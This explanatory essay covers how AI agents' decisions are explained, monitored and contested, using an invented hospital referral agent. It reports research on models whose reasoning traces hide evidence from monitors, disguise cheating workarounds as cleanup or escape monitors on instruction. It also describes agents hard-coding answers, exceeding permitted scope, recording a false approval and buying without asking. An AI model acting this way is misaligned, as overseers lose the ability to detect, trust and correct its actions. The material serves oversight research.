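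Suppose a letter describes the same symptoms but doesn't include the word "anxious". A reader who believed the "mild symptoms" account would predict a routine slot, but the invented agent would book an urgent one. On an ordinary batch of letters, the same reader might predict quite well, since most patients with mild symptoms do get routine slots. The new cases must therefore include some where the stated cause and other possible causes lead to different predictions.

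Developers run a more modest version of this test on a large scale. In the suite that OpenAI researchers introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a monitor reads a trace and answers a question about what the model did in that same run. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds of test in the suite:

- Intervention tests check whether the monitor can detect the influence of a planted change.
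- Process tests check whether the trace reveals the steps needed to solve the task.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict some feature of the final response that it has not seen, such as whether a piece of code cheats.

The outcome-property tests come closest to prediction, but they concern a run that has already happened. If a trace contains "I will now hard-code the expected answer", a reader can easily predict the cheating in that run, but can't tell from the trace when the model would cheat again.

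The suite's main measure, g-mean², is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad runs and clears 90% of the good ones scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears no good runs. One that flags runs at random with probability $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25, so a score near 0.25 may mean the monitor got no useful information from the trace.

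Chance can affect the results of intervention tests, as it can in the hint experiments, so researchers discard cases in which the planted change had too little effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) keeps only cases in which the change altered at least 5% of outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the OpenAI suite's datasets and a new filter for noisy cases, which should make it easier for outsiders to check developers' figures.

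### Traces in a pipeline of agents

Most of these experiments use a single model and a single question. In *Thoughts without Thinking*, Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues (2025) looked at traces in a working pipeline, where several language-model components pass text to one another. Their system at Intel Labs helps factory technicians with assembly, and they tested it on toy vehicles. Separate components plan, retrieve passages from the instructions, write the answer and check it for safety.

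They asked the assistant about the toys, such as how to remove the wheels, and about itself, such as what languages it could speak. They ran the pipeline with three small models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and with three "reasoning" counterparts that write a trace before answering. People and GPT-4o scored the answers and the traces from −1 (dangerous) to 1 (correct).

The models without traces gave better answers. Trace quality correlated only weakly with the quality of the answer that followed, and traces tended to be incomplete whether the answer was right or wrong.

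One question was what the toy's dump box connects to. The trace began with the toy and its instructions, but soon moved on to clutches, solenoids and gear shifts, which are parts of real vehicles. The answer then described a transmission system the toy does not have. Manuvinakurike and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on what is usually true of dump trucks, or that the retrieval component may have failed to supply the right passage.

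The conclusion that the trace offered no explanation seems too harsh for this example. The trace shows roughly where the text stopped being about the toy, and an engineer could test both suggested causes by replaying the question with the correct passage supplied. But the trace does not establish which cause is right, and it would be no use to a technician doing the work.

The weak correlation is also limited evidence that the traces are unfaithful. It compares the quality of the trace with the quality of the answer, whereas faithfulness concerns whether the trace produced the answer, and a faithful trace can contain bad reasoning. Noise in the scores would also weaken the correlation, and the GPT-4o judge agreed only modestly with the human reviewers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.48 on questions about the assistant and 0.28 on those about toys.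 The researchers did not edit any traces to see whether the answers changed. The abstract also states that such explanations do not help end users understand the system or achieve their goals, but the researchers ran the experiments offline and did not test this on users.

### Monitoring with an incomplete trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several companies and institutes, argues that a monitor doesn't need a full causal account, only a trace that reveals misbehaviour often enough to be worth reading. The researchers accept that some misbehaviour will escape notice and recommend monitoring traces alongside other safeguards. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading traces can catch far more than watching actions and outputs alone.

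The reply is strongest for tasks that a model cannot do without writing. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. For a long problem, it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back, so at least part of the work depends on the text. A developer can check whether a task is of this kind by turning off the written reasoning and seeing whether the model fails.

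This does not make the whole trace faithful. Suppose the invented agent had to reconcile forty blood tests from three hospitals before scoring a case. It might need to write out the dates and values, which an overseer could then check. But the word "anxious" could lower the score without appearing in the trace, because its effect needs no written working. Planted hints are a hard case for traces because an agent can be swayed by a hint with very little reasoning. A plan that needs ten coordinated steps is harder to carry out without writing any of it down.

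An incomplete trace can also answer narrower questions, such as whether an agent considered a rule before breaking it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on simulated cybersecurity challenges. AISI examined a subset of runs in which the model was more likely to go out of bounds. Every trace in that subset included discussion of the permitted scope, but the model often exceeded it anyway. Such a trace shows an investigator that the agent thought about the limit, even if it does not show why the agent went ahead. Reminding the agent of the rule may therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

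A trace that contains a plan to break a rule is good reason to intervene, but a clean trace is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, particularly on tasks the model could have done without the reasoning in the trace.

### Monitorability in late 2026

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing, including misbehaviour. In March 2026 the outlook for monitoring traces was fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models could do little to shape their own traces on request, which made the traces more trustworthy.

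Six months later the company was less confident. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. OpenAI said it was comfortable releasing Astra because the model was also less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

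The system card breaks the decline down by what the monitor could see:

| Material given to the monitor | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for longer traces |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter traces. Astra often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. Wording also mattered. On coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas Sol had described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment.

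One of the health tests closely resembles the referral case. OpenAI planted a change that shifted Astra's answers, and the trace, even when it was long, gave what the card calls an "independent-looking rationale". But Astra's final answers cited the planted change more often than Sol's did. An overseer who read only the trace on this test would have missed an influence that the answer sometimes disclosed, which is a good reason to read both.

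OpenAI attributes some of the improvement in the second row of the table to the monitor misjudging Sol's runs, not to Astra being more open. Astra can also sometimes escape monitors when testers instruct it to, and OpenAI's card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a further increase in some tests.

A likely reason for the decline is that Astra depends less on its trace. With reasoning switched off, it could do many more tasks than earlier models. According to the system card, AISI's results suggest that the length of task it can complete without a trace may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, because fewer tasks now require a model to write down its reasoning.

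OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how the way developers build models affects monitorability. The researchers assessed monitorability indirectly, by measuring what a model can do without a trace and how well it can control what its trace contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without a trace, as could models with certain designs. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its trace. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

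Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. The experts it interviewed feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI is fairly sure that architecture does not explain the increase in Astra's control over its trace.

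The concern extends beyond one company. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports from its own testing that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

Training might reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for traces that are informative about its own output. The reward does not come from a monitor, so it does not directly favor traces that a monitor would rate well. They tried this on three models whose traces had been deliberately degraded, and monitorability improved in all three. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not been degraded.

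This is encouraging, but a trace can predict an output and still leave out its cause. A reader who sees "The symptoms are mild, so I will book a routine slot" knows exactly what the invented agent is about to do. That trace would get a good reward under such a scheme even though it omits "anxious".

### Correlation and intervention inside the model

If the text is unreliable, an investigator may turn to a probe, but a probe shows only that information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

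Suppose a probe on the invented agent detects a pattern for "no blood result on file" in 90% of low-scoring cases and only 20% of high-scoring ones. The probe could give these figures whether the model lowers the score because the result is missing or because of something else those cases share. For example, one clinic might send short letters and rarely order blood tests, and the model might be responding to the short letters.

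To separate the two, the investigator has to change the internal activity and watch the score. A common method is activation patching:

1. Run the agent's scoring step with the blood result present, and save the model's internal activity at a chosen point.
2. Run the same step without the result.
3. At the chosen point, replace the activity in the second run with the saved activity from the first.
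4. See whether the score moves from 52 towards 64, the score with the result included.

If the score changes, activity at that point helps produce it. If it does not, the information may have been present but not used there, or the model may have another way to reach the same answer.

Any interference with a model's activity can upset its output, so a patch needs a control. *Bypassing the Rationale* tests reasoning traces by patching the model's activity at the words of the trace and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from matched patches elsewhere. If performance drops by 30 points at the trace and 28 elsewhere, for example, the trace had little special influence and most of the damage came from the interference itself. A much larger drop at the trace would indicate that the model was using what it had written.

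Intervention has its own weaknesses. Saved activity may carry more than the blood result the investigator intended, such as the length of the record. Like attribution, a successful patch explains only one step of a run. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends combining such methods with counterfactual tests and separate verifying models before anyone relies on a trace for a decision.

How much evidence an overseer needs depends on what she plans to do with it. A correlation can be enough for an alarm, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes screen a run first and other models then review it. If the probe on the referral agent is responding to short letters, a false alarm takes a few minutes of a clinician's time, but a hospital that relies on the same probe to retrain the agent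 to handle missing blood results may spend weeks on the wrong fault.

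## Finding what can be changed for recourse

A faithful explanation may not help anyone change a decision, because the cause it identifies may be something nobody can change. For example, a patient's age might lower their urgency score. Research on recourse focuses on causes that somebody can change, but most of it still concerns single decisions such as loans.

### The nearest change that alters a decision

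Much of this research starts from the definition of a counterfactual explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Such an explanation gives the values that led the model to return a certain score, and other values that would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, it changes the original values as little as possible.

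To find one, an optimiser keeps the model fixed and searches over inputs:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the model and $y'$ the output the person wants. The squared term penalises the gap between $f(x')$ and $y'$, and $d$ penalises the distance between $x'$ and $x$. In practice, the software finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$.

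The result depends heavily on how $d$ measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how widely it varies between people. If incomes typically lie \$10,000 from the median and the number of credit cards lies 1 from the median, a \$5,000 raise has a distance of 0.5 and cancelling one card has a distance of 1. This measure also favours answers that change only a few features, which are easier to read.

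A person can use a counterfactual explanation without understanding the model, but even a small change it describes may be impossible for them to make. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a single counterfactual may rest on a correct fact that the person cannot alter, so they recommend offering several different ones.

### Changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built feasibility into the search. They define recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model, and look for the cheapest action $a$ that achieves it:

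$$\min_a\ \mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

The set $A(x)$ contains only the actions open to this person. For example, nobody can reduce their age, and a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The output is a list of options called a flipset. In the paper's hypothetical example, a loan applicant could go from five credit cards to three, reduce a debt from \$3,250 to \$1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

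The method works for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. It can also prove that a person has no recourse, which a failed search for an action would not prove. In the experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the best action or prove that none existed.

The proof is only as reliable as the set $A(x)$. If the limits on income are too tight, the software will report that an applicant has no options when some exist. If they are too loose, it can report that someone has recourse when they would need to raise their income from \$50,000 to \$1 million.

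The term "fixed model" suits a loan applicant, who has no say in how the bank's model works, but it is too narrow for an AI agent, because the organisation that runs the agent can change its instructions, tools and permissions. If the agent is at fault, that organisation should have to make changes, not the person the agent has treated badly.

### Acting in a world where other things change

Both formulas treat features as if a person could adjust each one separately. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows how this goes wrong, using the example of a loan applicant who earns \$75,000 and has \$25,000 in the bank. The model approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches \$225,000. Her total is \$200,000, so she is \$25,000 short.

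A search for the nearest counterfactual would produce the advice to raise her salary to \$100,000 or her balance to \$30,000. But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary. Each extra dollar of salary then counts once as salary and another $5\times0.3=1.5$ times as savings, or 2.5 in total. She therefore needs a raise of only $25{,}000/2.5=10{,}000$ dollars, rather than the \$25,000 in the counterfactual. At a salary of \$85,000, her balance rises to \$28,000, and $85{,}000+5\times28{,}000=225{,}000$.

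Such advice can also fail altogether. A rice grower might learn that a higher field would improve the predicted yield. But a field 100 metres higher is also about 1°C colder, and the cold could cancel the benefit.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for actions in a causal model, a set of equations that states how each feature depends on the others:

$$\min_A\ \mathrm{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_A)\neq h(x),\qquad x_A=F_A\bigl(F^{-1}(x)\bigr)$$

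The last expression describes three steps:

1. Work backwards from the person's data to the background factors that the equations leave open ($F^{-1}$). For the applicant, 30% of \$75,000 is \$22,500, so \$2,500 of her balance comes from something else.
2. Replace the equation for whatever she acts on, here by setting her salary to \$85,000.
3. Run the altered equations forwards ($F_A$) to get her new data, including the balance of \$28,000.

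They also prove that the simpler approach, changing only the features that a counterfactual lists, produces exactly the situation the counterfactual describes if and only if those features affect no other features.

In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) distinguish two questions: what profile would have led to the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile? They found that the vast majority of published methods address only the first. Advice about actions also assumes that what would have worked last year will work next year.

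The weakness of the causal approach is that it needs equations that are often unknown in practice and must come from data or experts (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*). For example, an error in the 30% savings rate would lead to bad advice.

The same distinction applies to the invented referral agent. The score rose from 52 to 64 when the overseer added the missing blood result, left the rest of the record unchanged and replayed the run. But if the clinic sends the hospital an up-to-date record, it may also include other new entries, such as a prescription. The agent might then consult a different guideline at step 4 and reach a score that the replay did not predict. The overseer can check for this by replaying the run from step 2 with the record the clinic would send.

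### Changing earlier actions in a sequence

A loan applicant has one decision to reverse, but an agent's run is a series of actions, and the change that would have improved the outcome may lie several steps back. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents a method for finding a small number of actions that, had they been different, would have led to a better outcome.

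The process is modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ determine the reward $R(s_t,a_t)$ and the probabilities of the next state. The outcome is the sum of the rewards.

Probabilities alone cannot answer the question, because luck played a part in what happened. Suppose a therapist chose one topic for a session and the patient got worse. To find out what another topic would have done for that patient in that week, the calculation must keep the luck and change only the topic. Tsirtsis and colleagues do this with a formula called the Gumbel-Max model:

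$$S_{t+1}=\arg\max_{s}\ \bigl\{\log P(s\mid S_t,A_t)+U_{t,s}\bigr\}$$

Each possible next state has a score, the logarithm of its probability plus a random number $U_{t,s}$, and the state with the highest score occurs. Once the next state has been observed, the software draws sets of random numbers that would have produced it and reuses them with a different action. The resulting state can differ from the observed one only if the new action raises another state's probability relative to that of the observed state.

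The search allows at most $k$ changed actions. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the best average reward obtainable from state $s$ with $r$ steps left and $c$ changes still available, and let $\bar a$ be the action actually taken at that point. Then

$$h(s,r,c)=\max\Bigl(R(s,\bar a)+\sum_{s'}P_\tau(s'\mid s,\bar a)\,h(s',r-1,c),\ \ \max_{a\neq\bar a}\Bigl[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

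where $P_\tau$ gives the probabilities after accounting for the luck in the observed run. The algorithm either keeps the real action or spends one change on a better one. It starts at the last step and works backwards, so it never has to list whole sequences. For $n$ states, $m$ actions and $T$ steps, the work grows in proportion to $n^2mTk$. To find the smallest set of changes, an investigator can start at $k=1$ and raise it until the predicted outcome is good enough.

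Tsirtsis and colleagues tried this on simulated processes and on records from a clinical trial of therapy for depression. The records covered 73 patients, each with 10 to 20 weekly sessions. There were five levels of severity, and the possible actions were the 11 topics a therapist could choose. There are more than a million ways to change the actions in three of 20 sessions, but $n^2mTk$ is only 16,500.

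Allowing three changes improved the predicted outcome only modestly for most patients, but by more than 3% for a fifth of patients. For one patient, the average gain was 9.5%, and the suggested changes clustered around three sessions, the first as the depression began to worsen. The algorithm recommended replacing some sessions on restructuring negative thoughts with sessions on becoming more active. A clinical psychology researcher from the original trial said this was sensible because the restructuring techniques are very hard to use when symptoms are severe.

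One expert's agreement is encouraging, but nobody tested whether the changes would have helped. The probabilities came from the same patients' records, and therapists may have chosen topics for reasons that a five-level severity score does not capture. If they saved a topic for patients who were already recovering, it would look more effective than it was. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that the results depend on their choice of causal model, and they call for a study with the therapists who made the decisions.

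The algorithm does not transfer directly to language-model agents because their states include long texts, so nobody can list every state or fill in the probabilities. But an overseer can replay an agent's run, which is impossible with a patient's therapy. If each of the seven steps in the invented referral run had three alternatives, there would be 21 ways to change one step and 210 ways to change one or two. Replays also vary at random unless the developer has saved the random numbers the model used to pick its words. Several replays therefore show what a change usually does, which may differ from what it would have done in the original run.

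The smallest set of changes also depends on what counts as a better outcome. In the invented run, either of the two repairs tried earlier prevents the unapproved booking, but the patient gets an urgent slot only with the current record. Investigators also use such replays to decide which step was at fault, which is a separate question from how to help the patient.

### Who can make the change

Three kinds of people can influence what an agent does: the person affected by the result, the user who gives the agent work or approves its actions, and the operator who sets it up and runs it. In the invented case, the users are the clinic that sends the letter and the hospital clinician who signs off on scores.

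| Holder | Typical levers | In the invented referral case |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Supply a document, correct a fact, contest the decision | The patient can ask for a review |
| User | Reword a request, approve or refuse an action, undo it | The clinic can send the blood result, and the clinician can cancel the routine slot |
| Operator | Change permissions, tools, memory or instructions | The hospital can make the agent fetch current records and treat a timeout as "not approved" |

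Sending the blood result is a legitimate way to change the score, since it gives the agent medical information it should have had. But the clinic holds the result, and the patient cannot see that it is missing. Writing to the patient that "your score would have been 64 with a blood result" would be accurate but of limited use without details of whom to contact. It would be better to alert the clinic directly and tell the patient that the clinic has been alerted.

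The counterfactual also depends on an existing test result. A patient who has never had the test cannot assume that taking it would raise the score to 64, because the result might be normal.

Deleting "anxious" raises the score to 61, which also crosses the threshold of 60, but it would be a bad recommendation. The word may be true and useful to the doctor who sees the patient, and no patient should have to hide a symptom to be treated fairly. Yet if the software measured distance by the number of words changed, this deletion would probably be the nearest counterfactual, and a simple tool would list it first.

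The operator could exclude the word from the set $A(x)$ so that patients never receive that advice, but the overseer would then not see that the word wrongly affects the score. She needs one list of changes that are fair to ask of patients and clinics, and another of changes that alter the score when they should not. The operator should produce the second list, and can test systematically for words that have an unwarranted influence.

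Wachter and colleagues similarly point out that if a counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depended on race, but that race may still have mattered even if none of the counterfactuals change it.

Users sometimes have less control than they think. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a shopping agent with a budget of \$500 that finds the same item at \$425 and \$450. It buys the more expensive one because the agent's operator has a deal with the seller. The user sees a purchase within budget and has no reason to complain. Even a user who suspected the deal might not be able to fix the problem by rewording the request, because OpenAI's published rules for its models in February 2025 ranked the platform's and developer's instructions above the user's. The operator can change the agent's behavior, but an explanation that lists only the user's options would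 leave this out.

### When to explain

An explanation given after an action can help someone reverse it, but one given beforehand may prevent the mistake. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to get an urgent document to an office by 9 the next morning. The agent picks a \$150 courier. Afterwards, it can explain that the request was urgent and set no price limit, so the user can try to cancel or at least word the next request better. If the agent had explained its plan first, the user could have added a limit.

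They list several possible times for an explanation: during planning, after planning but before acting, after some or all of the actions, and at the end. They call the choice between these times an open research question. They argue for explaining before any irreversible action, but have not tested this proposal.

One argument for early explanation comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. A human agent who is unsure how far their authority extends can check with the person they represent. An AI agent that explains its plan gives the user a similar chance to correct it.

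A user who must confirm every action may as well do the task alone. The agent could ask only about important actions, but then it has to recognise them. OpenAI's Operator agent was supposed to ask before significant or irreversible actions, but Desai and Riedl cite a case in which it bought a Washington Post reporter a dozen eggs for \$31.43 without asking.

For the invented referral agent, the best time to inform each holder differs. The clinic should hear about the missing blood result right after step 2, while it can still affect the score. The clinician should see the proposed booking before step 7. The patient needs an explanation afterwards and a way to contest the outcome.

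The message to the clinician should be based on the log rather than the agent's summary, because in the faulty run the summary would have repeated the false approval.

### When recourse fails

Some actions cannot be undone. Riedl and Desai point out that a bank can often reverse an agent's unwanted purchase through a chargeback. But if a patient with a serious illness has already waited six weeks in the routine queue, an urgent slot would still help but would not restore the lost time. The operator should therefore put more effort into checking decisions like this before the agent acts.

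Recourse can also lapse. A clinic may send the blood result as advised, only to find that the hospital has updated the agent and the score is now too low. Artelt and colleagues set out a version of the search that guards against this:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \theta(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h'(x\oplus\delta)=y\quad\text{for every } h'\in\Delta\mathcal{H}(h)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $\theta$ is its cost, $x\oplus\delta$ is the input after the change, and $y$ is the desired outcome. The set $\Delta\mathcal{H}(h)$ contains every plausible later version of the model $h$, and the change must work for all of them.

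Suppose updates to the invented agent could shift any score by up to 3 points. With the blood result, the score would be at least 61 and the slot would still be urgent. Without "anxious", the score could fall to 58, so that change fails the test. For a real agent, the plausible versions are hard to list, because an update to a tool or an instruction can matter as much as a new model. A simpler remedy is for the hospital to promise to honour its advice for a fixed period.

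There can also be too many answers. Tsirtsis and colleagues found in their simulations that the number of distinct explanations grew rapidly with $k$ when the process was very uncertain, and they suggest keeping $k$ low. Options can also compete, as when an applicant can afford to pay off a debt or open two new accounts, but not both. Grouping the options by who can make the change, then ranking them by difficulty, gives each person a short list. The difficulty has to reflect what the change demands of that person, not just its distance in the data.

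Publishing the options creates a risk of gaming. Wachter and colleagues note that finding a counterfactual takes essentially the same calculation that attackers use to find small changes that fool a classifier. A change is safe to advertise if it would still be worth making when everybody makes it. If clinics learned that leaving out "anxious" got their patients urgent slots, some would leave it out, and the patients of more candid clinics would wait longer. Sending more blood results would also raise some scores, but by giving the hospital better information.

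Secrecy is a poor way to prevent gaming here, because it would also help the fault persist. Once the operator stops the word from affecting the score, clinics gain nothing by leaving it out.

The last difficulty is computing the best counterfactual. Artelt and colleagues reviewed the research on this and found that for combinations of models and for most single models, with exceptions such as decision trees, no known method is fast in every case, and probably none exists. They also prove that in some settings even getting close to the best counterfactual is hard in this sense.

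These results are about the worst case. Ustun and colleagues also describe their search as a hard problem, but their software solved it almost instantly for the linear models they tested. Other tools use shortcuts that usually find a workable change but cannot guarantee that it is the easiest to make. An overseer therefore should not tell a patient that nothing could have changed the outcome merely because a search found nothing.

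### A study of people using counterfactuals

Software can also help people choose between options by discussing them. Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo that explains a model's predictions of heart disease. Plain counterfactual tools can give absurd health advice, such as telling an overweight young patient to exercise less. The chatbot's tools considered only factors a patient can change, and the design calls for a language model to check a second time that the advice is practical.

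Thirty-four people took part online and played the role of patients. Fourteen were novices with little experience of chatbots, and 20 had used them before but had no technical knowledge of AI. Each person did three tasks:

| Task | Participants who succeeded |
|---|---|
| Identify why the predicted risk was high | 28 of 34 (82%) |
| Find a way to lower it | 32 of 34 (94%) |
| Work out the effect of a specific change | 30 of 34 (88%) |

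The experienced users scored about 19% higher than the novices, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p=0.006$). About 65% of the experienced users used the charts to verify the chatbot's advice, compared with 29% of the novices, who also rarely asked detailed follow-up questions. Both groups reported similar trust in the chatbot. Bhattacharya and colleagues see signs of over-reliance among the novices, although they did not measure it directly.

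The abstract claims that the chatbot was effective "in improving actionable recommendations". The main study shows that most people could get answers from this system, but it had no group that used counterfactuals without a chatbot, so it does not show that the conversation made the advice better.

Success at the tasks also doesn't mean that the advice would work. Participants found changes that lowered the model's prediction, but relying on those changes repeats the mistake in the loan example unless they also lower the real risk. The model's reported accuracy of 91.4% offers little reassurance, because most adults do not have heart disease and a model that always predicted "no" would also score well.

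### Rights to an explanation in European law

European law gives affected people some right to an explanation, but not a general right to recourse. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions made solely by automated means. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 on what this requires. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract following an automated credit check.

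The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests.

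The ruling does not require a company to name a change the person can make, but the GDPR separately allows people to contest many automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

In the invented referral run, whether these rights apply could depend on the false approval. The log records that a clinician approved the score, which suggests a person took part in the decision. Nobody did, so the patient has a good argument that the decision was solely automated. The hospital would discover that the approval was false only by checking it against the clinician's own records.

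Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right can apply even when a human makes the final decision. It covers only decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. This is narrower than a description that Artelt and colleagues quote, in which the Act gives the right to anyone subject to an algorithmic decision.

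The Act's general date of application, which covers Article 86, was 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for Annex III systems. Article 86 is not in the chapter that sets out those duties, so its own date appears unchanged. But it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so people may struggle to rely on it before December 2027.

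It is uncertain whether Article 86 would cover the invented agent. Annex III includes emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for healthcare, but ordinary referrals may fall outside both. Even if the article applied, the hospital might satisfy it by telling the patient that an AI system scored the case at 52 and that scores below 60 lead to a routine slot. The patient would still not know that a blood result was missing.

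## Auditing which words change an agent's action

Deleting "anxious" from one letter raised the invented referral agent's score from 52 to 61. Before acting on this, the hospital needs to know whether the word has the same effect in other letters, how many patients lose an urgent slot because of it, and whether other words cause similar harm. A sensitivity audit can answer these questions by changing chosen words or facts across many cases. Three similar methods are used to answer different questions.

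| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Which parts of this input contributed most to this output? |
| Robustness testing | Does the agent still do its job when the input is messy or unusual? |
| Bias testing | Does the agent treat some groups of people worse than others? |
| Sensitivity audit | Does this word change the agent's action, and should it? |

Swapping a man's name for a woman's on a CV is both a sensitivity audit and a bias test. But a sensitivity audit can also cover words unrelated to a protected group, and it can find harm in an agent whose average accuracy looks fine.

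"Sensitivity auditing" also has an older meaning, which is much wider than an audit of words. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), Saltelli and colleagues use it for organised scepticism towards the mathematical models behind public policy. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) gives a seven-point checklist for this, which includes a model's motivation, its hidden assumptions and the power relations around it. An auditor using this approach would ask who chose 60 as the referral agent's threshold, and why.

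### Warranted and unwarranted sensitivity

An agent's action should depend on some of the words it reads. If a clinic adds "chest pain" to a letter, the urgency score should rise. Sensitivity to "anxious" is unwarranted if adding the word lowers the score when the patient's physical symptoms are unchanged, though the word could still justify a different action, such as a longer appointment.

The audit can only measure the change in the agent's action. Someone who knows the work has to decide whether that change is warranted, preferably before seeing the results. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses "bias" for any systematic shift in a model's decisions caused by an attribute of the input, and leaves the question of whether the shift is unfair to a later review.

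Comparing the agent with clinicians can help auditors judge whether its response to a change in wording is warranted. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how changes to gender, style and format affect the treatment choices of language models and clinicians. But agreement with clinicians does not prove that a response is warranted, because research has also linked gender to disparities in the care that people provide.

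Too little sensitivity is also a fault. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three tool-using agents on 43 cases, each with and without a record decisive for the action. Withholding the record made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in about half of the completed runs. In 22 of the cases, the researchers instead altered a field so that it contradicted a condition for acting, which cut the rate of action by 55 to 70 percentage points.

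These drops are in the right direction, but an agent that still acts half the time when a decisive record is missing is not safe. An audit of the referral agent should include some changes that ought to matter, such as adding "chest pain" or removing the blood result, because otherwise an agent that ignored the letters would pass.

### How to run an audit

1. Choose the words to test.
2. Decide in advance which effects would be warranted, what counts as a changed action and how many cases to use.
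3. Build matched pairs, in which two copies of a letter differ only in the chosen word.
4. Run the agent on both copies from the same starting state.
5. Run some unchanged letters twice, to see how often the action changes by chance.
6. Compare the actions as well as the text.
7. Correct for the number of words tested.
8. Follow any effect through later steps and memory.

Attribution can help in step 1 by picking out influential words in a few faulty runs for the audit to test. Arcuschin and colleagues instead have a language model read 30 inputs from each dataset, without seeing the tested model's answers, and propose attributes that might matter. They then test each proposal on between 766 and 2,500 inputs. The overseer of the referral agent should likewise leave the letter that raised her suspicion out of the audit.

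Step 6 matters because an agent can act rashly even when its writing is cautious. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests a shopping agent whose options range from recommending a product to buying it. The study varies the wording of the agent's instructions but scores only the action it selects. For the referral agent, the overseer would compare the score, whether the agent asked for sign-off and which slot it booked.

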